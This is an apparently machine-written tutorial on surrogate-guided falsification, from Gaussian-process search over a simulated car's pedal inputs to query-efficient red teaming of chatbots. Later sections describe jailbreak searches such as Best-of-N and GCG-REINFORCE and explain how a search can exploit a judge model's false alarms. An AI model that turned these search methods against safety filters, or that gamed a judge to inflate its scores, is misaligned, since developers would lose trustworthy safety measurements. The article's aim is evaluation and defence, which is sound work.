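# Surrogate-guided falsification: using learned predictors to find inputs that make AI systems fail

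## Finding failures when every test is expensive

Falsification is the search for an input that makes a system break a stated requirement. Engineers use it when a system is too complicated to prove correct and too slow or expensive to test many times. In surrogate-guided falsification, they fit a fast learned predictor, the surrogate, to the tests they have already run and use its predictions to choose the next one. Researchers developed the method on simulated cars, aircraft and industrial controllers, and by 2023 they were applying it to language models.

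A common exercise in the field uses a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. The car's speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds, and the tester looks for a pattern of throttle and brake that breaks this limit. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes each pattern by ten numbers: seven throttle positions and three brake pressures at evenly spaced moments, with a smooth curve drawn through them. Suppose the tester can run only a few hundred simulations. A driver would immediately guess that full throttle breaks the limit, but an ordinary search program can only set the ten numbers and read the result, with no information about what the numbers represent.

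Random testing works poorly when only a limited number of tests can be run. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares falsification tools in a yearly competition that allows ten attempts per requirement and 1,500 simulations per attempt. Random testing never made the car exceed the speed limit. Part-X, which uses a surrogate, did so in all ten attempts, after about 35 simulations on average. By Part-X's estimates, at most about 0.07% of input patterns cause this failure, so random testing would need at least 1,400 simulations on average to find one. But using a surrogate doesn't guarantee success. Two other tools that use one, ARIsTEO and ConBO-LS, found no violation of the same requirement in any of their ten attempts, although ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it spread a single budget over all the car's requirements.

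When the system is a chatbot instead of a car, the input is a prompt instead of a pedal pattern, and the tester looks for prompts that draw a harmful or false answer. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for many different user messages that provoke offensive replies from the chatbot BlenderBot-3B. The search could send the chatbot no more than 20,000 messages, while the largest set of candidates held a million. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a generative model can take seconds to produce one output, and that judging the output reliably often requires a paid human rater or a second expensive model. Running several models through several benchmarks can cost thousands of dollars and take days.

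The same terms apply to both tasks. The car simulator and the chatbot are each the *system under test*. The tester treats it as a *black box*, supplying inputs and reading outputs without looking inside. The *requirement* is the condition the system must meet, and a *counterexample* is an input on which the system actually violates it. The *query budget* is the number of times the tester can run the system. The *surrogate* is a learned model that takes little compute to run and predicts what the system would do on an input, or what score the run would get.

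Most of these terms come from work on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) calls a system a black box if its inner model is unknown or too complex to reason about. The alternative to black-box methods is formal verification, which works from a mathematical description of the system and can prove that no failure exists. It scales poorly because it has to account for every possible execution. Researchers have verified properties of small neural networks from their weights, but they generally can't do this for networks with millions or billions of weights.

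Corso and colleagues also consider only *safety properties*, which are requirements that some bad event never happens. One concrete run in which the event happens is enough to refute such a property. In contrast, a run in which a good event has not happened yet does not refute a promise that it eventually will. "The car never exceeds 120 in the first 20 seconds" and "the chatbot never insults the user" are both safety properties. The first can be checked by applying a formula to the car's speed trace. The second needs a *judge*, a classifier or language model that reads the reply and decides whether it is an insult, and the judge can be wrong.

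### The search loop

Tools differ in their details, but a surrogate-guided search usually runs like this:

1. Run the system under test on a few inputs, chosen at random or spread evenly over the possible inputs.
2. Score each run by how near it came to breaking the requirement. For the car the usual score is *robustness*, the margin by which the run met the requirement, with a value below zero meaning a violation.
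3. Fit the surrogate to the inputs and scores collected so far.
4. Predict the scores of many untested inputs with the surrogate, and pick the next test by a fixed rule, the *acquisition function*.
5. Run the real system on the chosen input and score the result.
6. Add the result to the record and refit the surrogate.
7. Stop if the search has found enough counterexamples or the budget is spent. Otherwise go back to step 4.

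This is *online active learning*, because the surrogate changes while the search runs. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi, 2017) describes an early version. Its surrogate is a Gaussian process, a model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. In each round, the method scatters candidate inputs over the space, computes the probability that each one's score falls below zero, and draws the next test at random in proportion to those probabilities. Inputs that look safe are still tested occasionally, which gives some protection when the surrogate underestimates their chance of failing.

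Step 5 matters because an input that fails on the surrogate may pass on the real system. Such an input is called a *spurious counterexample*. Running it on the real system uses one query, and the result corrects the surrogate in the region where it was wrong.

The loop reduces the number of system runs but adds computation, so it can take longer overall. On one requirement for the simulated car, Silvetti and colleagues needed about 8.5 simulations on average, while the best of the standard methods they compared needed 43. Yet their search took 9.1 seconds and the standard one 4.9, because each simulation takes only about a tenth of a second and fitting the surrogate takes longer than that. If each simulation took an hour, the same reduction would save about a day and a half. Khandait and colleagues describe ARIsTEO as a tool for models this slow, which need hours for a single run.

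### One failure, many failures, or a failure rate

What the tester wants from the search affects how it should choose tests and when it should stop.

The simplest aim is to find one failure. If *x* is an input, *f*(*x*) is the run it produces and ψ is the set of runs that meet the requirement, the search looks for any *x* with *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ and can stop at the first. This is falsification in the strict sense, and it suits an engineer looking for a bug to fix. Corso and colleagues treat finding the most likely failure as a separate task. Given a probability *p*(*x*) for each input in real use, the search looks for the failing input with the largest *p*(*x*). A crash that requires a bizarre sequence of pedal movements is less urgent than one that ordinary driving could cause.

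Finding many different failures requires another rule. Once a search has found one counterexample, the surrogate predicts more nearby, so a search that only follows those predictions will keep collecting near-copies. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) identifies this as the drawback of falsification methods in general, which tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. Silvetti and colleagues left the problem to future work and suggested giving the search a memory of the areas it had already visited. It was the main problem for Lee and colleagues, who subtract a penalty from a candidate message's score if the message resembles failures already found. Variety matters a good deal with chatbots, because a developer learns little more from a thousand rewordings of an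 insult than from the first.

The third aim is to estimate how often failures occur. The quantity of interest is

*P*<sub>fail</sub> = E<sub>*x*∼*p*</sub>[ 1{*f*(*x*) ∉ ψ} ],

the average, over inputs as they arise in real use, of an indicator that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A guided search cannot report the share of its own tests that failed as an answer. It went looking for failures, so that share is too high, perhaps by a factor of thousands. Corso and colleagues describe the usual repair, importance sampling, which draws failing inputs more often than real use would and then gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. The method has to know how likely each test was to be chosen, and many searches for a single failure keep no such record.

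Huang and colleagues use the same surrogate to find failures and to estimate average performance, but choose inputs very differently for each. They look for failures by picking inputs whose predicted severity, plus an allowance for uncertainty, passes a threshold. They estimate average performance by picking the input that most reduces uncertainty about the average, whether or not it is likely to fail. This second rule does not depend on observed scores, so a tester can choose a whole batch before running any of it. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) presents a method for estimation alone, for cases where an expert must grade each answer. The method groups questions by a measure of difficulty and uses a cheaper model to decide how many expert grades each group should get.

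One surrogate can serve several aims. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) focuses on estimating the failure rate but also finds individual failures, including the most likely one. Doing both is attractive if there are enough runs. But a test that improves the rate estimate is often not the test most likely to fail, so a tester with thirty runs left may have to choose between estimating the rate and finding failures.

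### From robustness to language models

Falsification used robustness scores before it used surrogates. In 2006, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas published a robustness measure for requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The software packages Breach (2010) and S-TaLiRo (2011) then made it practical to search for inputs with low robustness. They relied on general-purpose optimisers such as simulated annealing, which takes random steps from its current input and tends to keep those that lower the score. It does not build a model of how the score varies across the input space.

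Learned predictors followed a few years later. Silvetti and colleagues credit Takumi Akazaki with using Gaussian processes for falsification in 2016, for requirements of the form "whenever this condition holds, the system must be safe". Their 2017 method handled a wider class of requirements, and others published related methods that year. In 2021 Corso and colleagues surveyed this work alongside other families of methods, which plan a path towards failure, train an adversary by reinforcement learning, or sample rare events. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, a plain-language companion to the survey, lists an open problem: how confident anyone should be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues have since covered the field in a university textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*.

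Lee and colleagues brought the loop to language models in 2023, and Huang and colleagues extended it in 2026 with surrogates trained in advance on other models' results. Researchers working on cyber-physical systems have not settled on a best method. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner among the eight tools in the 2026 competition, each of which was built on a different idea.

### What one test reveals about another

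A surrogate helps only if results on tested inputs help predict results on untested ones. The main question about using the method on language models is how well, if at all, prompts and their answers meet this condition.

The number of possible prompts cannot by itself be the obstacle with language, even though there are more than anyone could ever test. Prompts up to a fixed length, built from a fixed vocabulary, are finite in number, while the car's ten numbers already allow infinitely many patterns. Before anyone reduces the pedal movements to ten numbers, the problem is even worse, because each input is a whole curve over time.

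The search works on the car because similar patterns tend to get similar scores. Suppose the score can change by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs. If one run gets a positive score *s*, then no input within a distance *s*/*L* of it can fail, so a single simulation rules out infinitely many patterns. In practice nobody knows *L*, and the score may jump at some inputs. A Gaussian process therefore gives a probability instead of a guarantee, and Part-X assumes only that the score is locally continuous.

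At the other extreme, suppose a program accepts six-digit codes, crashes on exactly one, and behaves identically on the rest. There are only a million codes, but no surrogate can help, because each failed guess rules out one code and gives no information about the others. The tester should expect to try about half a million codes.

Most systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and where a system falls can depend on how the tester sets up the prediction. Silvetti and colleagues built a toy problem with one input between 0 and 1 and a requirement with two conditions. The search needed about 55 evaluations on average to find a failure with a single surrogate for the combined score, but about 17 with a separate surrogate for each condition. The set of inputs was the same, but one of the two separate scores was a smooth curve that the surrogate could learn from a few tests.

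Text has no ready-made distance of this kind. Adding the word "not" changes a prompt by only three letters but may reverse its meaning. The usual substitute is an *embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The surrogate then works on those numbers much as it would on throttle positions. But prompts with similar meanings may not fail together. Step 4 of the loop is also harder in practice, because most points in an embedding space correspond to no prompt that anyone has written, whereas every point in a box of numbers is a valid test. Lee and colleagues therefore search a *prompt pool*, a fixed collection of candidates, and in one version of their method also try small edits to those prompts.

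A chatbot may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that passed a few tests may still fail later. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) found that, among prompts with the same number of failures in a few tries, information from the prompts themselves helped predict which would fail when the researchers sampled more answers.

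## Scoring how close a run came to failing

Pass-or-fail verdicts give a search almost no guidance until it finds its first failure. Few pedal patterns push the simulated car over its speed limit, so a tester who recorded only verdicts would usually collect hundreds of identical passes. One of those runs may have peaked at 60 and another at 119, and the second is the better one to continue from. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, compare speed traces that get the same verdict and show that a numerical margin still distinguishes them. An optimiser can then keep changing the input to lower the margin until it drops below zero and the run fails. A surrogate also needs the margin, because a model fitted only to pass verdicts has no basis for predicting a failure anywhere.

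### Robustness in signal temporal logic

For cars and aircraft, the margin comes from the requirement, which engineers write in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a version of temporal logic for measured quantities such as speed. The basic statements are inequalities such as speed ≤ 120. Engineers combine them using "not", "and" and "or", and use two other operators to specify when a statement must hold. "Always" means that it holds at every moment in a given time window, and "eventually" means that it holds at one moment or more in the window.

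A short set of rules turns any such formula, together with a recorded run, into one number, the robustness:

| Requirement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ *c* | *c* − speed |
| not A | minus the robustness of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A, over a window | the smallest value of A in the window |
| eventually A, over a window | the largest value of A in the window |

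"And" and "always" are scored by the lowest margin among their parts or moments, because one failure violates them. "Or" and "eventually" are scored by the highest, because they hold if any one part or moment does.

The gearbox requirement from the previous section has the label AT1 in the yearly competition, and in STL it reads "always, from 0 to 20 seconds, speed ≤ 120". The margin at each moment is 120 minus the speed. Because the requirement uses "always", the robustness is the smallest margin, which is 120 minus the highest speed in the window. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through two runs. In one, the throttle is fully open at the first three of its seven control points and closed afterwards. The car peaks at 119.6 within the window, so the run scores about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly after the 20 seconds are up, when the requirement no longer applies. In the other run,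 the throttle stays fully open and the car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the score is about −0.2 and the run is a counterexample.

The rules also handle nested requirements. In one benchmark, five cars drive in a line. At every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two must reach 15 within the next 30 seconds. For each starting moment, the tester takes the largest gap in the next 30 seconds and subtracts 15. The robustness is the smallest of these results.

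The sign of the score reliably shows whether the run failed, except that a score of exactly zero doesn't settle it. The size is a less reliable guide to how close the run came to failing. It measures distance in the system's output, so a score of +0.4 means the car was 0.4 short of the limit, but it doesn't show how far the pedals would have to move for the car to reach that limit. The size also depends only on one moment of the run, here the 20-second mark.

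### Plateaus

Robustness stops guiding the search if many different runs get the same score. Under requirement AT51, whenever the gearbox shifts into first gear during the first 30 seconds, it must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. AT54 is the same requirement for fourth gear. The gear signal takes only the values 1 to 4, so the margins cannot shrink gradually, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that the score gets stuck at fixed levels such as 0.5. A run that holds first gear for 2.6 seconds scores no lower than one that holds it for 20 seconds, although it came much closer to failing. Their search, in which a language model proposes the inputs, found no violation of either requirement in ten attempts of up to 100 simulations each.

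A plateau matters much less when failures are common. AT52 and AT53 have the same form as AT51 but cover second and third gear, and random testing falsified them after about 4 and 19 simulations on average. It falsified AT51 in one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations.

One remedy is to write a better score by hand. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool ATheNA averages robustness with a score that engineers design after studying the model. For AT51 and AT54, its developers gave robustness a weight of zero. Their score for AT51 rewards heavy braking and throttle positions near 35%, 0% and 50% at the first three control points. The success of a handmade score depends on how well the engineer guesses where the failures are. The handmade score helped on AT51, where ATheNA found failures in four of ten attempts. On AT54 it led to no failures,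 while random testing found failures in three of ten attempts.

Other remedies change the information the search uses. Zhang and colleagues mention versions of robustness that measure margins in time, such as how long before a deadline an event occurs, which could distinguish 2.6 seconds from 20. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) spreads the tests over the system's possible outputs instead of using robustness to guide them. The tool FReaK learns how the outputs evolve over time instead of how the score varies, and it falsified both AT51 and AT54 in every attempt, after fewer than nine simulations on average.

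### The scale problem

A score can also mislead when a requirement combines signals measured in very different units. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). In other words, the engine must be at or below 4,000 rpm or the speed must be above 20. The rule for "or" makes the score at each moment the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20.

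Suppose the engine is at 3,000 rpm. The engine margin is 1,000, and the score is 1,000 whether the car is doing 10 or 50. The score therefore gives the search no information about speed, even though breaking the requirement takes a slow car and a fast engine at the same moment. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the engine margin 60 times larger and the search harder still, although the car and the requirement would be the same. Under "and", the score is the smallest margin, so a quantity with a small range can keep one with a large range from affecting it. If a car with four gears must keep its gear below 5 and its speed below 120, the gear margin is never more than 4, so the speed affects the score only when it is within 4 of the limit.

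The problem comes up often because, as Zhang and colleagues note, most requirements in industry have the form "if this happens, that must follow", which is equivalent to "either this does not happen, or that follows". In each round, their algorithm picks one part of the requirement and tries to lower that part's margin alone, so it never compares the two margins. It treats the choice of part as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the reward is the drop in the margin divided by the size of the margins seen so far. This division removes the units, and in their experiments changing the units made almost no difference to the search.

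ForeSee, another competition tool, scores a run by computing a numerical margin for one chosen part of the requirement and only true or false for the rest. If it chooses speed in the example above, the score is the smallest value of speed − 20 among the moments when the engine is above 4,000 rpm. The sign still shows correctly whether the run met the requirement, and the rpm values can't mask the speed. But if the engine never passes 4,000 rpm during a run, there are no speeds to score, so the choice of part matters. ForeSee chooses the part with a tree search over the formula, which tries the different parts and runs more simulations on those whose scores have been falling.

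### Scores for text

No formula measures how close a chatbot's reply came to being an insult, so a judge has to score it, and each kind of judge lacks some property that robustness has.

A safety classifier can give a number between 0 and 1. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, takes the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the answers "Yes" and "No" when asked whether a reply is harmful, and computes

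*p*<sub>harm</sub> = *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No)).

A surrogate can be fitted to this number much as to robustness, but the number measures how sure the classifier is, not how far the chatbot was from causing harm. A confusing reply may score 0.5 because it is hard to read. If the classifier is very sure about most replies, the scores bunch near 0 and 1, and the search is back on a plateau. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier findings that such classifiers tend to be overconfident, and that their confidence is less reliable on replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

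Rubrics describe near misses more directly. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* graded each reply as 1 (explicit refusal), 2 (indirect refusal), 3 (partial compliance), 4 (compliance with reservations) or 5 (full compliance). Grades of 3 and above counted as harmful, so a tester can explain why a 2 is a near miss. Language models can apply rubrics too. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), one model writes five yes-or-no questions for each malicious goal, with "yes" meaning that the goal was achieved, and a judge model uses them to check the reply. Counting the yeses would give six levels. Rubrics lack fine detail, and most replies from a well-trained chatbot are plain refusals that share the lowest grade. They also lack a fixed unit. A surrogate that treats grades as ordinary numbers treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, which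 it may not be.

When a judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, a tester can build a graded score by adding up several of them. *AutoRed* (2025) sends each prompt to six small models and counts how many give an unsafe reply, for a score from 0 to 6. It then trains another model to predict this score from the prompt alone, which avoids running all six models on every prompt. The score measures how many models a prompt works on, which can differ from how close it came to working on the one model the tester cares about.

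### One prompt, many outcomes

Unlike the car simulator, a chatbot can answer the same input differently each time. A prompt therefore has a *failure probability*, the chance that a reply to it breaks the requirement. Even a perfect judge would evaluate only one sampled reply at a time.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much this matters. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests did not get the same label all 20 times. The unstable requests were often ones where the harm is debatable. Among 112 requests about copyright, 89% were clearly unstable, while none of the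 15 about self-harm were.

For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time. That may be good enough for a benchmark average, but not for finding rare failures. A prompt that fails one time in 20 violates "the chatbot never does this", but it passes ten runs in a row about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60). Repeats also reduce the number of prompts a search can cover, since a budget of 1,000 runs allows only 100 prompts if each is run ten times. Larsen recommends one run per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperature and more above that. A surrogate can avoid some of these repeats by pooling single runs of similar prompts, if similar prompts fail at similar rates.

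Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, 5% to 12% of requests changed label between seeds. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding differences in the hardware and partly to the judge, which alone caused at least 9 of the 81 label changes for one model.

### How often judges are wrong

*Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated attack tool that reported a large number of successes against a model. When people read the replies, most turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, and the scorer had reacted to the phrase. The paper explains this with Bayes' rule. Let *π* be the share of attempts that really succeed, *η* the chance that the judge flags a real success and *φ* the chance that it flags a harmless reply. The share of flagged replies that are real successes, the judge's *precision*, is

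*πη* / (*πη* + (1 − *π*)*φ*).

For simple scorers that look for telltale phrases, the paper puts *η* at about 0.9 and *φ* at about 0.3. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, precision is about 3%, meaning that about 97 of every 100 reported failures are false.

Trained classifiers do better, but their precision also falls when harmful replies are rare. Gao compared judges with human labels on 596 replies to requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. HarmBench's own classifier had a precision of 83.5% and caught 97.4% of the harmful replies. Close to half of the replies in the set were harmful, so these figures imply that the classifier flags about 16% of harmless replies. On a set where only 1% are harmful, its precision would drop to around 6%. Precision on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a search, unless someone measures it again on replies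 from that search.

General chat models acting as judges made the opposite mistake. When the three that Gao tested flagged a reply as harmful, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies. Adding one sentence of refusal before the harmful text changed their verdict to "harmless" in 39% to 88% of cases. A guided search would record the prompts that produced these replies as safe and move away from them. These models are small by 2026 standards and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the low catch rates may not hold for stronger judges.

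### How a search exploits the judge

A search can raise a judge's score by finding worse replies or by finding replies that the judge scores too high, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. The more replies the search tries, the more of these scoring errors it will find. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. A search that draws 10,000 harmless replies can expect ten false alarms, and if it keeps the replies with the highest scores, it will report a failure even though the model never failed.

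*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured this on real attacks, with 6,642 human labels. The researchers ran five attack methods against four open models and kept only the replies that one judge, a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had scored as harmful. By the paper's counts, people labeled 1,437 of these replies harmful and the other 5,205 harmless, so about 22% of the judge's positives were correct. (The paper swaps the two percentages.)

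Best-of-N makes small random changes to the characters of a request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the reply that a judge rates as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the methods, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. GCG-REINFORCE uses the judge's score directly to improve the prompt. On its results against Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge ranked harmful replies above harmless ones no better than chance (0.48, where 0.5 is chance). JailJudge scored 0.64 on results from GCG, a similar attack that doesn't use a judge's score. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as the attacks went on.

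None of these attacks uses a surrogate, but a surrogate would probably make the problem worse, because it learns from the judge's mistakes as if they were real failures. If the judge wrongly flags refusals that quote the request, the surrogate will predict high scores for prompts with quotable phrases, and the acquisition function will pick more of them. Rerunning the chatbot helps with an ordinary spurious counterexample but not with this kind, because the judge is likely to repeat its mistake.

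Judge errors can also make a search look worse than it is. *ASTRA* (2025), which tests AI coding assistants, reports a drop in the measured success rate in one comparison and, after manual inspection, attributes it mainly to mistakes by the judge used during the search.

### Checking the finds

Since 2021, the organisers of the car and aircraft competition have rerun reported counterexamples through a separate checker. In 2025, Khandait and colleagues could not confirm some counterexamples from FalCAuN, a tool that samples signals at intervals and can miss what happens in between. The checker also rejected several counterexamples for a neural-network controller, but people inspected them and found they were correct. So both the scorer and the checker can be wrong even when the requirement is an exact formula. With an exact formula, though, someone can check which is right by looking at the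 trace.

For text, a second judge is a weaker check than it sounds. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gave four other judges an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies, all of which the first judge had flagged as harmful. On average, the four did only slightly better than guessing. One of them was the HarmBench classifier, which agreed with people 90% of the time in Gao's test. The two results are compatible because the first judge had already removed the easy cases, as it would in a search. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that all the others got wrong. A second judge is more useful if it is a different kind from the first, and it should be one whose scores the search never used to choose tests.

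Collecting several flagged replies to the same harmful request also helps. If each has a 22% chance of being real and the errors are independent, it takes about 13 to be 95% sure that at least one is real. In practice the errors are often correlated, because a judge that misclassifies one refusal will misclassify others like it.

That leaves human review, at least of a sample. By reading 100 random flagged replies, people can estimate the judge's precision to within about ten percentage points. Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by this precision, which corrects for false alarms but not for missed failures. To estimate those, people also have to read some replies that the judge passed. Reviewers make mistakes too. Two annotators in Gao's study checked 80 harmful replies that a judge had missed, and they disagreed on five. In two of those five, the refusal at the start of the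 reply had misled the annotator as well as the judge.

When the failure is a wrong answer rather than a harmful one, the judge compares the reply with a reference answer, which may itself be wrong. Suppose a search writes its own arithmetic questions and one of them has the wrong solution. Every correct reply to that question counts as a failure and gets the worst possible score, so the surrogate steers the search toward similar questions. A person or an independent method therefore has to verify the reference answer before the result is recorded. ProEval includes a check on the questions it generates.

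## Predicting the score and choosing the next test

After a few dozen runs, a tester has a list of inputs with their scores and must decide which untested input to run next. For every candidate, the surrogate gives a predicted score and a measure of how wrong that prediction could be. The possible error matters a lot, because a candidate with a predicted robustness of 30 is a poor choice if the predictions are usually right to within 5, but a decent one if they are often wrong by 40.

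The usual surrogate for this job is a Gaussian process. Researchers call a search that combines one with an acquisition function *Bayesian optimisation*.

### How a Gaussian process predicts a score

A Gaussian process treats each unknown score as a random quantity. Before any tests, every input has the same expected score *m* and the same standard deviation *s*. Scores are more strongly correlated for inputs that are closer together. In Silvetti and colleagues' definition, the scores at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution.

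The *kernel* is the formula for how strongly two scores vary together. A common one is the squared-exponential kernel,

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *s*² exp( −(*x* − *x*′)² / 2ℓ² ),

where the length ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Inputs one length apart have a correlation of 0.61. At two lengths it is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01, so a test gives almost no information about inputs further away than that.

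After *n* tests, the score at a new input *x* still has a normal distribution, with mean and variance

*μ*(*x*) = *m* + **k**ᵀ*K*⁻¹(**y** − *m*)

*σ*²(*x*) = *s*² − **k**ᵀ*K*⁻¹**k**.

Here **y** lists the observed scores, **k** lists the kernel values between *x* and each tested input, and the matrix *K* holds the kernel values for every pair of tested inputs. The mean is *m* plus a weighted sum of the differences between the observed scores and *m*. The inverse of *K* keeps two nearly identical tests from counting twice. The variance is *s*² far from all tested inputs and smaller near them.

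For a fixed kernel, the variance depends on which inputs have been tested but not on their scores. So when ProEval estimates average performance, it can choose a whole batch of prompts before running any of them.

If the same input can give different scores, as with a chatbot, the tester adds a noise variance to the diagonal of *K*. The model then averages over neighbouring tests instead of passing exactly through each observed score.

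The slowest computation is inverting *K*, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of tests, so going from 100 tests to 1,000 makes each fit about a thousand times slower. This matters mainly when the system under test is fast and the search needs many thousands of runs.

### One update by hand

Suppose the input is a single number *x* between 0 and 1, such as a throttle position held for the whole run. The tester uses a prior mean of 50, a standard deviation of 40 and a kernel length of 0.3. Robustness was 80 in a run at *x* = 0.2 and 30 in a run at *x* = 0.6, so neither run failed. The first score is 30 above the prior mean and the second is 20 below it. The two inputs are 0.4 apart, so their correlation is 0.41.

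Consider *x* = 0.4. It lies 0.2 from both tests and has a correlation of 0.80 with each. The two tests therefore get equal weights of 0.80 / (1 + 0.41) ≈ 0.57, and the predicted score is

50 + 0.57 × 30 − 0.57 × 20 ≈ 56.

The variance formula gives 40² × (1 − 2 × 0.80² / 1.41), for a standard deviation of about 12.

Now consider *x* = 0.9. Its correlation is 0.61 with the test at 0.6 but only 0.07 with the test at 0.2. The weights come out as 0.70 and −0.22, and the predicted score is

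50 − 0.70 × 20 − 0.22 × 30 ≈ 29,

with a standard deviation of about 31. The negative weight looks odd at first. It arises because the score fell between 0.2 and 0.6, and a smooth curve that is falling tends to keep falling for a while.

The chance of a violation is the part of each normal distribution that lies below zero, Φ(−*μ*/*σ*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. At 0.4, zero is 4.6 standard deviations below the prediction, so the chance is about two in a million. At 0.9, zero is less than one standard deviation below the prediction and the chance is about 17%, so the tester runs 0.9 next.

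The lowest predicted score, 24, is elsewhere, at about 0.74. But the standard deviation there is only 16, so the chance of a violation is about 7%. A search that used only the predicted score would have picked this worse test.

Noise would weaken these conclusions a little. If scores from repeated runs of the same input had a standard deviation of 20, the prediction at 0.9 would move towards the prior mean, to about 36, and the chance of a violation would be about 14%.

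### Rules for choosing the next test

Several acquisition functions would also choose 0.9 or a point near it, but they are designed for different goals and soon choose different points. The table compares three of them on four candidates.

| Candidate | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of violation | Expected improvement | Lower confidence bound (*β* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 56 | 12 | near 0 | 0.1 | 32 |
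| 0.74 | 24 | 16 | 7% | 9.7 | −8 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 31 | 17% | 12.6 | −32 |
| 1.0 | 35 | 36 | 16% | 11.8 | −37 |

*Probability of violation* suits a tester who needs only one counterexample, because it doesn't account for how bad the failure would be. It is a special case of the older probability of improvement rule, which picks the input most likely to score below some target *τ*. For falsification, the natural target is zero. Optimisers commonly use the best score so far instead, which can make the search favour very small improvements. In the example, the best score is 30, and an input just above 0.6 has a nearly 80% chance of scoring lower, but probably only slightly.

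*Expected improvement* also takes the size of the gain into account. If *y*<sub>best</sub> is the lowest score so far, it computes the average of max(0, *y*<sub>best</sub> − score), which for a normal distribution is

EI(*x*) = (*y*<sub>best</sub> − *μ*)Φ(*z*) + *σφ*(*z*), with *z* = (*y*<sub>best</sub> − *μ*)/*σ*,

where *φ* is the standard normal density. It suits a search for the lowest score anywhere, meaning the worst violation. It keeps working after the first failure, since a score of −40 still improves on −20.

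The *lower confidence bound* has the same goal but lets the tester control how much the search explores. It picks the input with the smallest *μ* − *βσ*. Setting *β* = 0 sends the search to 0.74, where the predicted score is lowest, while *β* = 2 sends it to 1.0, the edge of the range, where the uncertainty is greatest. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2025) uses *β* = √(0.125 ln(2*j* + 1)) after *j* simulations. After two runs *β* is about 0.45, which would send the search to about 0.84, and *β* stays below 1 even after a thousand runs.

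Thompson sampling draws one random curve from those plausible under the Gaussian process and tests the input where that curve is lowest. The randomness makes the search explore, so the method has no setting for how much to explore.

A tester who wants to map the whole failing region needs a *level-set* rule, which looks for inputs whose verdict is still in doubt. One version picks the input with the smallest |*μ*|/*σ*. As long as every predicted score is positive, it ranks the candidates exactly as the probability of violation does. The two rankings can differ after a failure. Suppose the run at 0.9 scores −20. The probability of violation is now close to 100% all around 0.9, so a rule that maximizes it would choose a near-copy of the failure. The level-set rule instead tests at about 0.74, where the updated model predicts that the score crosses zero. Ramezani and colleagues trace this rule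 to reliability analysis, where engineers estimate failure probabilities and need to locate the boundary of the failing region. They drop the absolute value because a tester who wants a counterexample gains little from inputs on the safe side of that boundary.

### Inputs that change over time

The ten numbers that describe the car's pedal pattern are its values at moments fixed in advance. Adding moments allows more kinds of curve but gives the surrogate more dimensions to learn.

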